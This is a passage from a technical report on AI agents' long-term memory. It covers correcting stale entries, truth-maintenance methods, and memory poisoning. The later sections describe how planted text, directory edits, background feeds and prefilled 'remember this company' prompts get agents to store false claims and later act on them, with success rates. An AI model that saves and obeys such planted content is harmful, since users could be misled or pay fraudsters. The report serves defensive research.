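The dates include the year. *StaleBench* (November 2026), a study of outdated memories, found that the harm they caused depended partly on the order of the entries and on whether the prompt showed the year. In one comparison, two systems had identical top results for every question, but the answering model's scores differed by at least 29.5 points when the prompt left out the dates. Developers should therefore keep the order consistent and retest the agent if they change it.

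The software should also avoid showing the model several entries from the same message. Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer than expecting it to notice their shared source.

### When an action needs a fresh check

A stored link to the evidence is useful only if the agent opens it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six memories about a business and let them open the sources of two before making a decision. One memory warned against repeating a discount that had driven customers away. A later record had withdrawn the warning, and an agent would see that record if it opened the warning's source.

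In the first experiment, six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the warning's source in about one run in five. When the warning was out of date, they followed it anyway in 77% of runs, and ten other models, each from a different organisation, did so in 63%. The agents erred mainly in choosing what to check. In the first experiment, whenever an agent chose to open the right source, it followed the newer record. When the software replaced one of the agent's two choices with that source, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

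Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no clear benefit. But when Nakayashiki added one sentence telling the agents to give priority to memories that stated a limit on an action they were considering, correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. This rule suited the test because the outdated warning concerned the most tempting action. It may do less well when the outdated memory is about something else.

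For the purchasing agent, a broader rule would be to make a fresh check if both of these are true:

- The agent would act differently if the entry were false or out of date.
- A mistake would be costly, hard to undo or harmful to someone else.

The check has to use a source that could contradict the entry, so another note based on the same message doesn't count. If the agent can't make the check, it should ask the user or leave the action undone. Applied to the late-orders notes, the rule gives these results:

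| Action | Entry it depends on | Fresh check |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user what the October query returned | The 14 rows | None, if the agent gives the date and range |
| Cite the number of late orders in a complaint to the supplier | The 14 rows | Run the query again and look for further pages of results |
| Ask the supplier whether it has moved | The user's remark | None |
| Send a signed contract to an address in Leeds | The user's remark | Confirm the address with the supplier, using contact details already on file |
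| Suggest looking into the cause of the delays | The agent's suspicion | None |
| Advise dropping the supplier because of its move | The agent's suspicion | Run the query again and compare delivery times before and after the move |

For the riskiest actions, the software should enforce the rule rather than rely on the model to check. It could, for example, block the tool that sends contracts until the current session's log contains the supplier's confirmation.

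Entries that forbid something need checking too. For example, the store might contain the instruction "Place no orders with this supplier until it has cleared the late ones." The supplier might clear them within a month, but an agent that never checks could keep refusing to order from it for a year. The agent should keep to the ban while it reruns the late-orders query, then ask the user whether to lift it.

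## Correcting a memory and what was inferred from it

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier for its new address, and the supplier replies on 25 November that it has never moved. The user checks and agrees that a different supplier moved to Leeds. By then, besides the user's remark, the memory store holds the agent's suspicion that the move caused the delays, a supplier profile with an address in Leeds, a plan to send the contract there, and a task to compare delivery times before and after the move.

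The entry "The user said on 12 October 2026 that the supplier had moved to Leeds" is still true, but the remark is no longer evidence of the supplier's address. The agent now has to find everything that was based on the supplier having moved.

### Why changing one entry isn't enough

If the agent only overwrites "Leeds" with "Bradford" in the profile, the suspicion about the delays stays in memory. An agent that later reads both could conclude that the supplier had moved to Bradford. Deleting the remark also leaves the suspicion in place, and it erases the clue to what went wrong. The system may also extract the move again if it reprocesses the October chat.

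Agents often fail at even simple corrections. In their study of ignored proposals, Chen and colleagues also looked at arrangements that users later changed. Hermes kept the outdated value in 27 to 47% of these cases.

A model that decides which stored facts to delete may delete unrelated ones. *StaleBench* tested a method that retrieves the five stored facts nearest to each new statement, then asks a model to keep, rewrite or delete each fact. In one run, the model deleted facts about people and things that the new statement didn't concern. For 13.3% of facts, no version, old or new, appeared in the search results.

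Keeping the old and new values side by side can confuse the agent. In *When Does Memory Help?* (September 2026), a study of agents that use tools, searches sometimes returned both values, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. The study provisionally recommends a memory that overwrites the old value when a fact changes. But overwriting loses earlier values, as Wang, Liu and colleagues found in *PACMI* (October 2026) when they tested a system in which a model rewrote outdated memories in place. It answered only 42% of questions about earlier states correctly, while every method that kept the old text scored at least 95%.

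A store can avoid both problems by keeping the old value as history and leaving it out of ordinary searches, as Qin and Lu recommend.

### Was it an error or a change?

The right correction depends on whether the supplier never moved or moved and then came back. In both cases its address is now in Bradford, but different entries lose their support:

| Entry | If the supplier never moved | If it moved back on 20 November |
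|---|---|---|
| The supplier's address is in Leeds | It was never right | It was right until 20 November |
| The agent suspects that the move caused September's delays | Withdraw it | Keep it as an unchecked suspicion |
| The agent plans to send the contract to Leeds | Withdraw it | Withdraw it |
| The user said that the supplier had moved | Keep it, with a note that the user was mistaken | Keep it |

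An entry's validity time and recording time distinguish these cases. If the supplier never moved, the Leeds address was never valid, although the store listed it from 12 October to 25 November. The recording times show why the agent wrote to that address on 3 November.

Zep's graph has both kinds of date, but Qin and Lu point out that such graphs settle conflicts by timestamp and cannot reopen an earlier decision. Correcting a claim that was never true then looks much like updating one that has changed.

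### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when the reasons fail. A justification is a set of statements that together support a conclusion, and a conclusion may have several. The program labels every statement "in" or "out":

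*x* is in if it is an accepted premise, or if at least one of its justifications contains only statements that are in.

When a premise is no longer accepted, the program relabels the conclusions that depend on it, then the conclusions that depend on those. It keeps the justifications, so it can restore a conclusion if its support returns.

Suppose the purchasing agent's store holds three premises and four conclusions:

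| Statement | Justifications | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1. The supplier has moved to Leeds | The user's word | In | Out |
| P2. The query returned 14 late orders | The tool result | In | In |
| P3. The supplier asks customers to allow an extra week until January | The supplier's email | In | In |
| C1. The move may have caused the delays | P1 and P2 together | In | Out |
| C2. Send the contract to Leeds | P1 | In | Out |
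| C3. Allow an extra week for new orders | C1 alone, or P3 alone | In | In |
| C4. Tell the warehouse to expect later deliveries | C3 | In | In |

The supplier's reply puts P1 out. C1's only justification includes P1, so C1 goes out, and so does C2. C3 loses its first justification, but the supplier's email still supports it, so C3 stays in and so does C4. A program that withdrew everything connected to P1 would have discarded C3 and C4 needlessly.

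The labels show whether a statement has support, but not how strong that support is, so C1 has to keep the word "may" while it is labeled "in". The second justification for C3 must also be independent of the first. If P3 were a note the agent had written after hearing the user's remark, it should fail along with P1.

Conclusions can also support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent later cites C4 as a reason for C3, because the warehouse is already expecting later deliveries. If P3 then fails, C3 and C4 could each remain accepted only because of the other. To prevent this, a program can first withdraw all the doubtful conclusions, then restore only those it can reach from premises that are still accepted.

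Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based system labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. C3 would have two sets, {P1, P2} and {P3}. The agent can see what follows if the supplier is in Leeds and what follows if it isn't, without relabelling the store each time. This would be useful before anyone has checked the address, since it shows which plans depend on the answer. But the number of sets can grow very quickly.

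### The AGM theory of belief revision

Truth maintenance keeps track of reasons. A theory published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and known as AGM after their initials, instead sets out rules that any rational change of belief should obey. The guiding principle is minimal change, which means giving up no more than the new information requires. To accept a claim *p* that contradicts its beliefs *K*, an agent first removes whatever implies that *p* is false, then adds *p*:

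*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here \* stands for revision, ÷ for removal and + for addition.

The AGM rule called Success requires an agent to accept the new claim when it revises its memory. But the person making a correction may be mistaken, so the agent has to decide whether to believe the correction before it applies AGM theory.

The Recovery rule requires that removing a belief and then adding it back should restore everything that the agent believed before:

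*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*

Suppose the supplier does move to Leeds next spring. If the store records this only as the undated belief "the supplier has moved", restoring that belief would also restore the suspicion that the move caused delays the previous September.

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, rejects Recovery and applies most of the other basic rules to a memory system called Kumiho, published in March. To change an entry, Kumiho adds a new version, links it to the one it replaces, and moves a pointer to show which is current. It never edits the old version. "Depends_On" links connect conclusions to what they depend on, so the software can list the conclusions that may need rechecking.

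Kumiho passed all 49 automated tests of whether it followed the AGM rules. These rules govern how beliefs change and don't ensure that the beliefs were right to begin with. A model can store a mistaken inference that contradicts nothing, so AGM can't guarantee Park's claim that the graph contains no fabricated information and therefore leaves the model nothing to hallucinate from.

### When nobody announces the change

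The supplier said outright that it had never moved, but often the only sign of a change is a remark about something else. *STALE*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work and, months later, that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take it into account.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. *STALE* calls these propagated conflicts. It asks three kinds of question about each scenario:

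- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

A model passes the second question only if it rejects the false premise. The best model answered 55.2% of all the questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure doesn't describe the strongest models of December 2026. Often the system found the new information but didn't apply it. *TRACE* cites figures from *STALE* showing that one memory system, LightMem, gave unsuitable advice in 78.6% of the cases where it had retrieved the relevant update.

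Some of the answers that the benchmark counts as correct are uncertain. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. *STALE* treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An assistant that changed the stored address would be recording an inference as a fact. It would do better to mark the address as doubtful and ask the user whether they have moved.

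### Following the links

Several systems published in 2026 apply truth maintenance to agents' memories. They differ mainly in where the dependency links come from.

In *MEMOREPAIR* (May 2026), Zhao, Dai and colleagues first measured what happens without cascading repair, or repair that extends to everything derived from a changed item. They deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools that stored procedures relied on, and then tested six memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-Mem. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions still used invalidated information. When the researchers left the store unchanged, the figure was 100%, so every action in the test depended on an affected memory, and the results don't apply to an agent's actions in general.

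Their own system, MemoRepair, works in four steps:

1. It withdraws the changed item and everything derived from it, however indirectly.
2. It looks for a way to rebuild each withdrawn entry from evidence that still stands.
3. It chooses which entries are worth rebuilding.
4. It returns a rebuilt entry to use only if the entry passes its tests and everything it needs has also passed.

For the third step, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the system rebuilds entry *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The system maximises

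Σ (*w*ᵢ − λ*c*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever entry *i* needs entry *j*

where *w*ᵢ is the entry's value, *c*ᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. The condition prevents the system from rebuilding a plan while leaving out the address that the plan uses.

When the links were complete, no invalidated information stayed in use. The first step guarantees this, as would discarding everything, but the other steps allow some entries to return. After corrections, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other, using 57% and 76% of the resources needed to try repairing them all. However, it assumes that every link has already been recorded.

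Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption in PACMI, where human annotators supplied the links. PACMI labels each entry as active, in need of verification, kept only as history, or superseded. On 300 questions about 100 cases, it made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from checking whether a question assumed something outdated. Without the cascade, PACMI made 11 errors, but the increase from 3 could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the model usually saw five entries, including the new evidence, so it could often infer the consequences itself.

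In Tether, a model writes the links. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it on agents that release software. In one example, a library passes its security check because it uses a model signed with a valid key. Weeks later, a notice says the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library. An agent with an ordinary memory finds the entry "passed verification" and publishes the library.

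Tether records what each check depended on when it stores the result, because the relevant facts are usually available then. Before the agent reads a stored pass, Tether follows these links and changes the pass to "not established" if anything it depended on has failed. With GPT-6 luna, an agent using ordinary memory published 62% of the items whose failure was further up the chain of dependencies. Tether reduced this to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything each time.

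*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) describes StateGraph, which also relies on a model but tests each proposed link. The model considers what would happen to the second statement if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second statement would fail, and weak if it would only become weaker or uncertain. If nothing would change, there is no link. StateGraph withdraws a conclusion only when a strict link fails and no independent support remains. It marks a weakly dependent conclusion as uncertain unless other support remains.

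For C1 in the late-orders example, the model would check whether the move could have caused the delays if the supplier had never moved. It couldn't, so the link is strict. The same test would give C3 a weak link, because the supplier's email also supports the extra week.

*TRACE* reviews an agent's old memories when the agent returns to a project that others have continued without it. A model looks for events during the absence that might undermine those memories, then checks each suspected conflict against the evidence. No one has to record the links between events and memories in advance, but the system must look for them again at each return. On the propagated conflicts from *STALE*, *TRACE* used about 2.3 times as many tokens as simpler methods.

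This table compares the sources of the links and the errors in each system's own tests:

| System | Who supplies the links | Valid entries wrongly withdrawn | Invalid entries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoRepair | Assumed to be complete | Not measured | None with complete links |
| PACMI | Annotators | None, but the test had no dependent entry that should have survived | None |
| Tether | A model, when it stores a result | 9.6% of passes that were still valid | Led to 0.3% unsafe releases |
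| StateGraph | A model, which also tests them | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| TRACE | A model, when an agent returns | 1.7 to 7.4% | 0.5 to 1.6% |
| Kumiho | Links between stored versions | It lists conclusions for review | Depends on the stored links |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Yiqi Wang is also the lead author of the PACMI, Tether and StateGraph papers, and each team built the benchmark it used. The wrong withdrawals also have different causes. All of Tether's came from a cautious rule that treats a pass as unreliable as soon as a newer version of anything the pass depends on appears. StateGraph's rate would have been 25.0% if it had marked every connected conclusion as outdated.

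### When links are missing or wrong

Following recorded links is the easy part of correcting a memory. *Grounded Continuation* (May 2026) describes a program that finds every recorded dependent of a withdrawn claim in less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns of conversation. In one example, a team chooses a piece of software based on three assumptions. When one fails, the program flags that choice and leaves an unrelated decision about access control alone. He, Hu and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the right conclusions given the links it has. But a language model extracts those links from the conversation, and the proof doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

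Losing even a few links can leave many affected entries in use. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random from MemoRepair's records and counted the affected entries that stayed in use. The last column is a rough calculation made for this report. It assumes that each entry depends on a chain of 19 links and is missed if any one of them is lost, so the share missed is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁹, where *p* is the share of links removed.

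| Links removed | Affected entries still in use | Expected with a chain of 19 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 32% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62% |

Real dependencies branch, so 19 shouldn't be read as the actual length of a chain. But the close match suggests why small gaps matter. Long chains of notes built on other notes are fragile even if a model records almost every link. In Tether's test, where most chains were short, removing 5% of the links led to unsafe releases in only 5.8% of the cases at risk.

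Models miss more links when the reasons and the conclusion arrive at different times. Tether's model recorded 99.8% of the links when the user stated them in the same session as the check, 84.0% when the user stated them one verification session earlier, and 65.8% when the user stated them two verification sessions later. In the latter two cases, unsafe releases rose to 9.4% and 22.1%, respectively. Nearly all unsafe releases involved a missing link. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items whose chains had a gap and 1 of the 370 whose chains were complete.

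The choice of model also matters. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, 30% of the items at risk went out. About half of these errors came from missing links. In the rest, the model had never recorded a failure, so there was nothing to follow.

Testing the proposed links can remove false ones but can't recover true links that the search missed. In 50 test cases, StateGraph's search proposed 62.5% of the true links, so more than a third were never tested. Without the test, wrong withdrawals rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so it may make the same mistake at every stage. Wang and colleagues also admit that they didn't record how many times they ran each experiment.

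Links based on citations cover only what existed when the agent wrote the entry. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested entries such as a list of the user's important contacts, defined as people the user had met a certain number of times recently. When the links came from the model's own citations, the system missed 16.9% of the items that needed updating after records changed and 32.4% after the user changed a definition. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later or dropped out of the time window.

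The purchasing agent could have the same problem with the entry "This supplier has the most late orders this year." The entry can cite the late orders recorded by October, but a later one from another supplier could make it false. The entry therefore needs links to the query, the period it covers, and the rows it returned.

If developers can't get reliable links, a cruder option is to have the software treat every earlier check as unsettled after any recorded failure. In Tether's main test, this was as safe as following the links for failures further up the chain, but it needed 32% more checks. The extra checks may well be worth it when the store is small or a mistake would be very harmful. Wang and colleagues advise verifying everything when links are incomplete and even one bad release would be unacceptable.

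### Noticing a change and repairing the entry

Finding an affected entry doesn't guarantee that the agent will replace it with a correct one. Xu and colleagues separate the two steps with this formula:

share correct = (1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

Here *m* is the share of changed items the system fails to notice, *r* is how often it correctly repairs the ones it notices, and *a* is how often the ones it misses happen to be right anyway.

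After users changed a definition, a memory system that detected none of the changes had correct values for about 7.5% of the affected items. Another system, which detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to work out the new values, was correct on about 6.7%. A test that checked only the final answers would have rated the two about equally, although the first needs better links to detect changes and the second needs a better way to calculate the new values.

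Larger models repaired entries far better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of the changed values right when it saw every relevant record, but a single repair could take more than 44,000 tokens. Having a model write a small program to compute the value also improved on Qwen's own attempts. The purchasing agent should therefore rerun the query to update a count of late orders rather than asking a model to revise the old sentence.

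### A correction procedure

No study has tested these steps together, but they follow from the results above:

1. Save the correction as a new item in the evidence log, with its source. If its reliability is unclear, mark the old claim as disputed and block risky actions that depend on it.
2. Decide whether the old claim was wrong from the start or has stopped being true, and set its dates accordingly.
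3. Follow the links from the claim and take everything they reach out of use before repairing anything.
4. Look for missing links. Search the store for the same people, places and events, and check the log for entries that the agent wrote while the old claim was in its context. For each one, ask a model whether the entry would still hold without the claim.
5. Keep an entry if independent evidence still supports it. Otherwise withdraw it, or rebuild it from the evidence log without showing the model the old wording.
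6. Keep withdrawn entries as history, with the reason, and exclude them from ordinary searches. If the system extracts the same claim from the same message again, the software should reject it.
7. List any actions that the agent took because of the claim, and tell the user about those that may need undoing.
8. Test the result with a question that assumes the old claim, such as "Now that the supplier is in Leeds, which depot is closest?"

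Some repairs will fail or have to wait, for instance because a database is offline. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (October 2026) proposes adding unfinished checks to the next round of repairs, so that the system doesn't lose them when something else changes.

In the late-orders case, the agent would withdraw the Leeds address, the suspicion, the contract plan and the task of comparing delivery times. It would keep the 14 rows and the extra week. It would also tell the user about the letter it sent to Leeds on 3 November. The store should record that the cause of the delays is unknown again, because an agent that finds no explanation there may infer the old one again from the same chat.

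#### Deleting information at a user's request

A deletion request needs different treatment because keeping the old entry as history would defeat its purpose. The software has to remove the original message and every copy, including those in backups and any quotations stored in the links.

Independent support for an inference matters less when a user asks the agent to forget a memory than when they correct one. Suppose a user asks the agent to forget that they are ill, and the agent has also inferred the illness from hospital appointments in their calendar. The appointments still support the inference, but the user presumably wants it gone too. The agent should ask whether the request covers one message or everything it knows about the subject. If the user wants everything forgotten, the agent should also make sure it doesn't infer the illness again in later sessions.

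Once the message is gone, the system can rebuild only what other evidence supports. On one of MemoRepair's benchmarks, 5.1% of the candidates for repair returned after deletions and 33.1% after corrections, which supply replacement information. Rebuilding also has to remove the old version. Xu and colleagues found that a memory that refreshed its entries but kept the old ones continued to use items whose source records no longer existed. In a separate test, every store of derived memories they measured still revealed information after a user withdrew consent.

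Deleting entries from a memory store doesn't change a model that has already been trained on them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a model trained on records of tool use. Removing the stored entries raised the model's score for suppressing the deleted information only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Further training to make the model forget raised the score to 86.4%, which still isn't complete removal.

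After deleting an item, the software can keep a record of its identifier and the deletion date, but none of its content. If restoring an old backup brings the item back, the software can use this record to delete it again.

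## Keeping outsiders' false claims out of memory

The error about the supplier's address was accidental, but outsiders can also plant false entries in an agent's memory on purpose. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Suppose a fraudster edits the supplier's listing in an online business directory to show a different bank account. The purchasing agent reads the listing and saves the account number without noting that it came from the directory. Weeks later, an agent preparing a payment finds the number in its own memory store and has no reason to suspect that a stranger supplied it.

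Prompt injection, an older attack, hides instructions in text that a model will read, and it normally works only while that text is in the context window. Memory poisoning has to succeed only once, when the agent writes the entry, and the damage may not show straight away. In one test in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rewrote outside text as the user's own history or an established procedure in 99% of cases. Only 8% led to an unauthorised action in the next task, so a low rate of harmful actions doesn't mean that the memory has no poisoned entries.

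### Four routes into memory

In June 2026, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four ways in which outside text can reach an agent's long-term memory:

1. The text tells the agent to save something, and the agent obeys.
2. The agent has a standing rule to save anything useful, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
3. The context window fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses everything in it, including the outside text.
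4. The agent turns a finished task into a stored procedure, including any step that the outside text suggested.

They also list nine weaknesses that leave these routes open. Two are in the models, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a sentence came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't ask for trusted and untrusted sources to stay apart in summaries. The other five are in the surrounding software:

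- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and its storage.
- Text from every source shares one context window.
- A long enough document can trigger summarising while the planted text is still in view.
- Nobody inspects new procedures.
- Some agents treat each error-free run of a procedure as proof that it works, then build on it.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases. After each task, they checked whether the planted claim was in the memory store. If it was, they opened a new session with a related request to see whether the claim influenced the agent.

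| Planted text | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes | Influenced OpenClaw once stored | Influenced Hermes once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to save something | 18% | 43% | 44% | 86% |
| A conditional order | 68% | 76% | 14% | 93% |
| A claim repeated to look important | 45% | 85% | 11% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 65% | 6% | 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 73% | 12% | 35% |
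| A harmful step in a new procedure | Not applicable | 58% | Not applicable | 62% |

Both agents ran on the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences come from their software. Hermes saves more freely and loads its stored memory into every new session, which helps it remember but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw sees a stored entry only if it searches for it. Multiplying the two rates for plausible false facts shows that about 27% of all attempts against Hermes succeeded from start to finish, compared with 0.5% against OpenClaw.

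Other models might give different results. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also pasted the planted text straight into the prompt, labelled as untrusted outside data. Deployed agents may not receive such a label.

Two later studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to these agents. In tests for *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026), planted text got into Claude Code's memory in 48 to 83% of attempts, depending on how the researchers wrote it, and could still take effect after a long series of harmless exchanges. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), a benchmark, found that poisoning had less effect when the store already held a long, harmless history, because the false entries competed with the others in searches. Most laboratory tests start with a nearly empty store, so they may overstate the risk to an agent that someone has used for months.

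### Misinformation read in the background

An agent can pick up false claims while its user is away. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news feeds and other sources. By default, these checks run in the same session as the user's conversation, and the user sees nothing unless the agent reports something.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) traces false claims through three stages. The agent first reads a claim in the background (exposure), then keeps it in the session or saves it to a file (memory), and later gives advice based on it (behaviour).

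The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted posts that contained misinformation but no hidden commands. Some posts recommended a software version with a known security flaw. Others promoted the riskier of two invented financial services or cited academic papers that don't exist. Five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts.

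When the user asked a related question in the same session, the most easily misled agent followed the false claim in 61% of runs, and the agent set up to be sceptical did so in 17%. Supportive comments under a post influenced the agents more than a moderator's name on it. This favours attackers, who can create several accounts much more easily than they can become moderators.

The researchers then tested whether the claims lasted into a new session. They varied how strongly the user asked the agent to save its memory, and whether the agent read only the planted post or a feed in which one post in 20 was false. The agents had no web search in these runs:

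| User's request | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| A polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| An instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

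As a baseline, the top row shows that the agents didn't give the bad advice without the polluted memory. It also limits the finding, because false claims reached long-term memory only when the user asked the agent to save something, though the user never asked it to save the post. With web search available, the highest rates of misled answers fell from 75.6% to 42.2% for the single post and from 17.8% to 11.1% for the mixed feed.

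The mixed feed is closer to ordinary use, but its sample is small. Five agents and nine scenarios make 45 runs per condition, so 17.8% is eight runs. The study used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February removes uneventful background checks from the session's transcript, but it doesn't run those checks in a separate session.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

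The best documented real cases involve marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies had put on their websites, which free tools make easy to add. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, including a security vendor.

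This is strong evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Microsoft didn't measure how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the request or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

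The other public evidence is weaker. Dash and colleagues cite 2025 reports on Gemini and Amazon Bedrock as real-world incidents, but both describe attacks demonstrated by security researchers. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a threat model, Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which describes how a web page could plant a fake travel agency in an assistant's memory. It includes a short simulation that Faizan calls a concept, and it reports no victims. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that such attacks have worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of these sources documents a theft or other loss caused by a poisoned memory. However, such a loss would be hard to recognise because the user would see only a bad recommendation.

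### Why hedges and filters don't stop a confident liar

The fraudster's directory listing contains no hedge to preserve, so a memory entry that records it faithfully is just as false. Kwon found that agents tend to act on claims stated without hedges, which gives attackers a reason to sound certain.

Filters that look for suspicious wording have the same weakness. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Retraining that filter on examples of memory poisoning didn't help.

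*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a deliberately crude attack on Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. A model wrote 360 short, false exchanges about 120 questions from LongMemEval, such as one giving the wrong number of playlists. These exchanges made up only 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0% with Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions. Aegis's filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false exchanges, since detecting an error like the wrong number of playlists requires having the correct number to compare it with.

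The test favours the attacker, who knows the questions in advance and can add complete entries that look like past conversations with the user. A web page couldn't normally add such entries.

#### Ranking trusted sources higher

Aegis also gives each entry a trust level based on how it arrived, and uses this to rank search results. Leaving out minor terms, the score is

*score* = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

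where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are weights. Trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for outside text. An outside entry therefore ranks above one of the user's if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ.

With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the required lead is 0.175. The false entries led by 0.32 because they repeated the words of the questions, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the required lead to 0.544. Accuracy under attack recovered to 47.5%, but true information from outside became almost impossible to find. When there was no attack and the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%.

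Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this formula works, but only two were tested, so the conclusion rests mainly on the arithmetic. The suggested alternative is to limit how many retrieved entries can come from outside, which would keep false entries from crowding out the rest without excluding all outside text. Nobody has tested it yet.

### Keeping outside text in a separate store

A stricter approach keeps outside text out of trusted memory until something other than the text itself justifies adding it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), which covers attacks that spread from agent to agent, proposes one store for untrusted candidates and another for trusted entries. The model can't move an entry between them by itself, because the software controls the move and accepts only structured entries with little authority. The agent therefore loses some freedom to write notes in its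 own words.

Isolation can begin before anything reaches the store. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026), separate worker agents read tool results and pass back only values in a fixed format. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, isolation alone reduced successful attacks to 2.19%, and further checks reduced them to 0.78%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. But AgentSys protects the context window, not long-term memory, and a false value can still fit the required format, as a fraudster's account number does if it has the right number of digits.

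*Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), a study of planted memories that stay dormant until a later session, includes a prompt with a simpler rule, which lets the agent save something only if the user's own typed message asks it to. This blocks instructions hidden in documents, but it also stops the agent from saving useful notes unprompted. The rule wouldn't have helped in the heartbeat tests, where the user did ask the agent to save its findings. It could also fail with the buttons that Microsoft found, because the planted request appears in the user's message box. The software should therefore label any text filled in by a link as coming from that link, even after the user presses send.

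### Following the source through derived entries

Keeping outside claims in a separate store does little good if a claim can leave it through a summary. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways outside text can lose its label. The agent may paraphrase it, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted copies may look like independent confirmation.

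Both Louck and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* have software carry the label forward. If a claim *q* rests on the sources *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

authority(*q*) ≤ min{authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ)}

The software determines a text's authority only from its own records, so rewording a directory listing or adding "confirmed by the user" to it can't raise its authority. The drawback is that one outside sentence lowers the authority of a whole summary unless the system tracks each claim separately.

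The labels matter most when the agent is about to do something risky. Before a payment, Louck's system makes these checks:

1. It identifies the value that matters, such as the account number.
2. It checks whether any untrusted entry suggested that value. If none did, the payment can go ahead.
3. If one did, it looks for at least two independent, trusted sources that support the value.
4. If it doesn't find them, it asks the user. Approval covers one payment of a stated amount to that account and expires after use, so nobody can switch the account afterwards.

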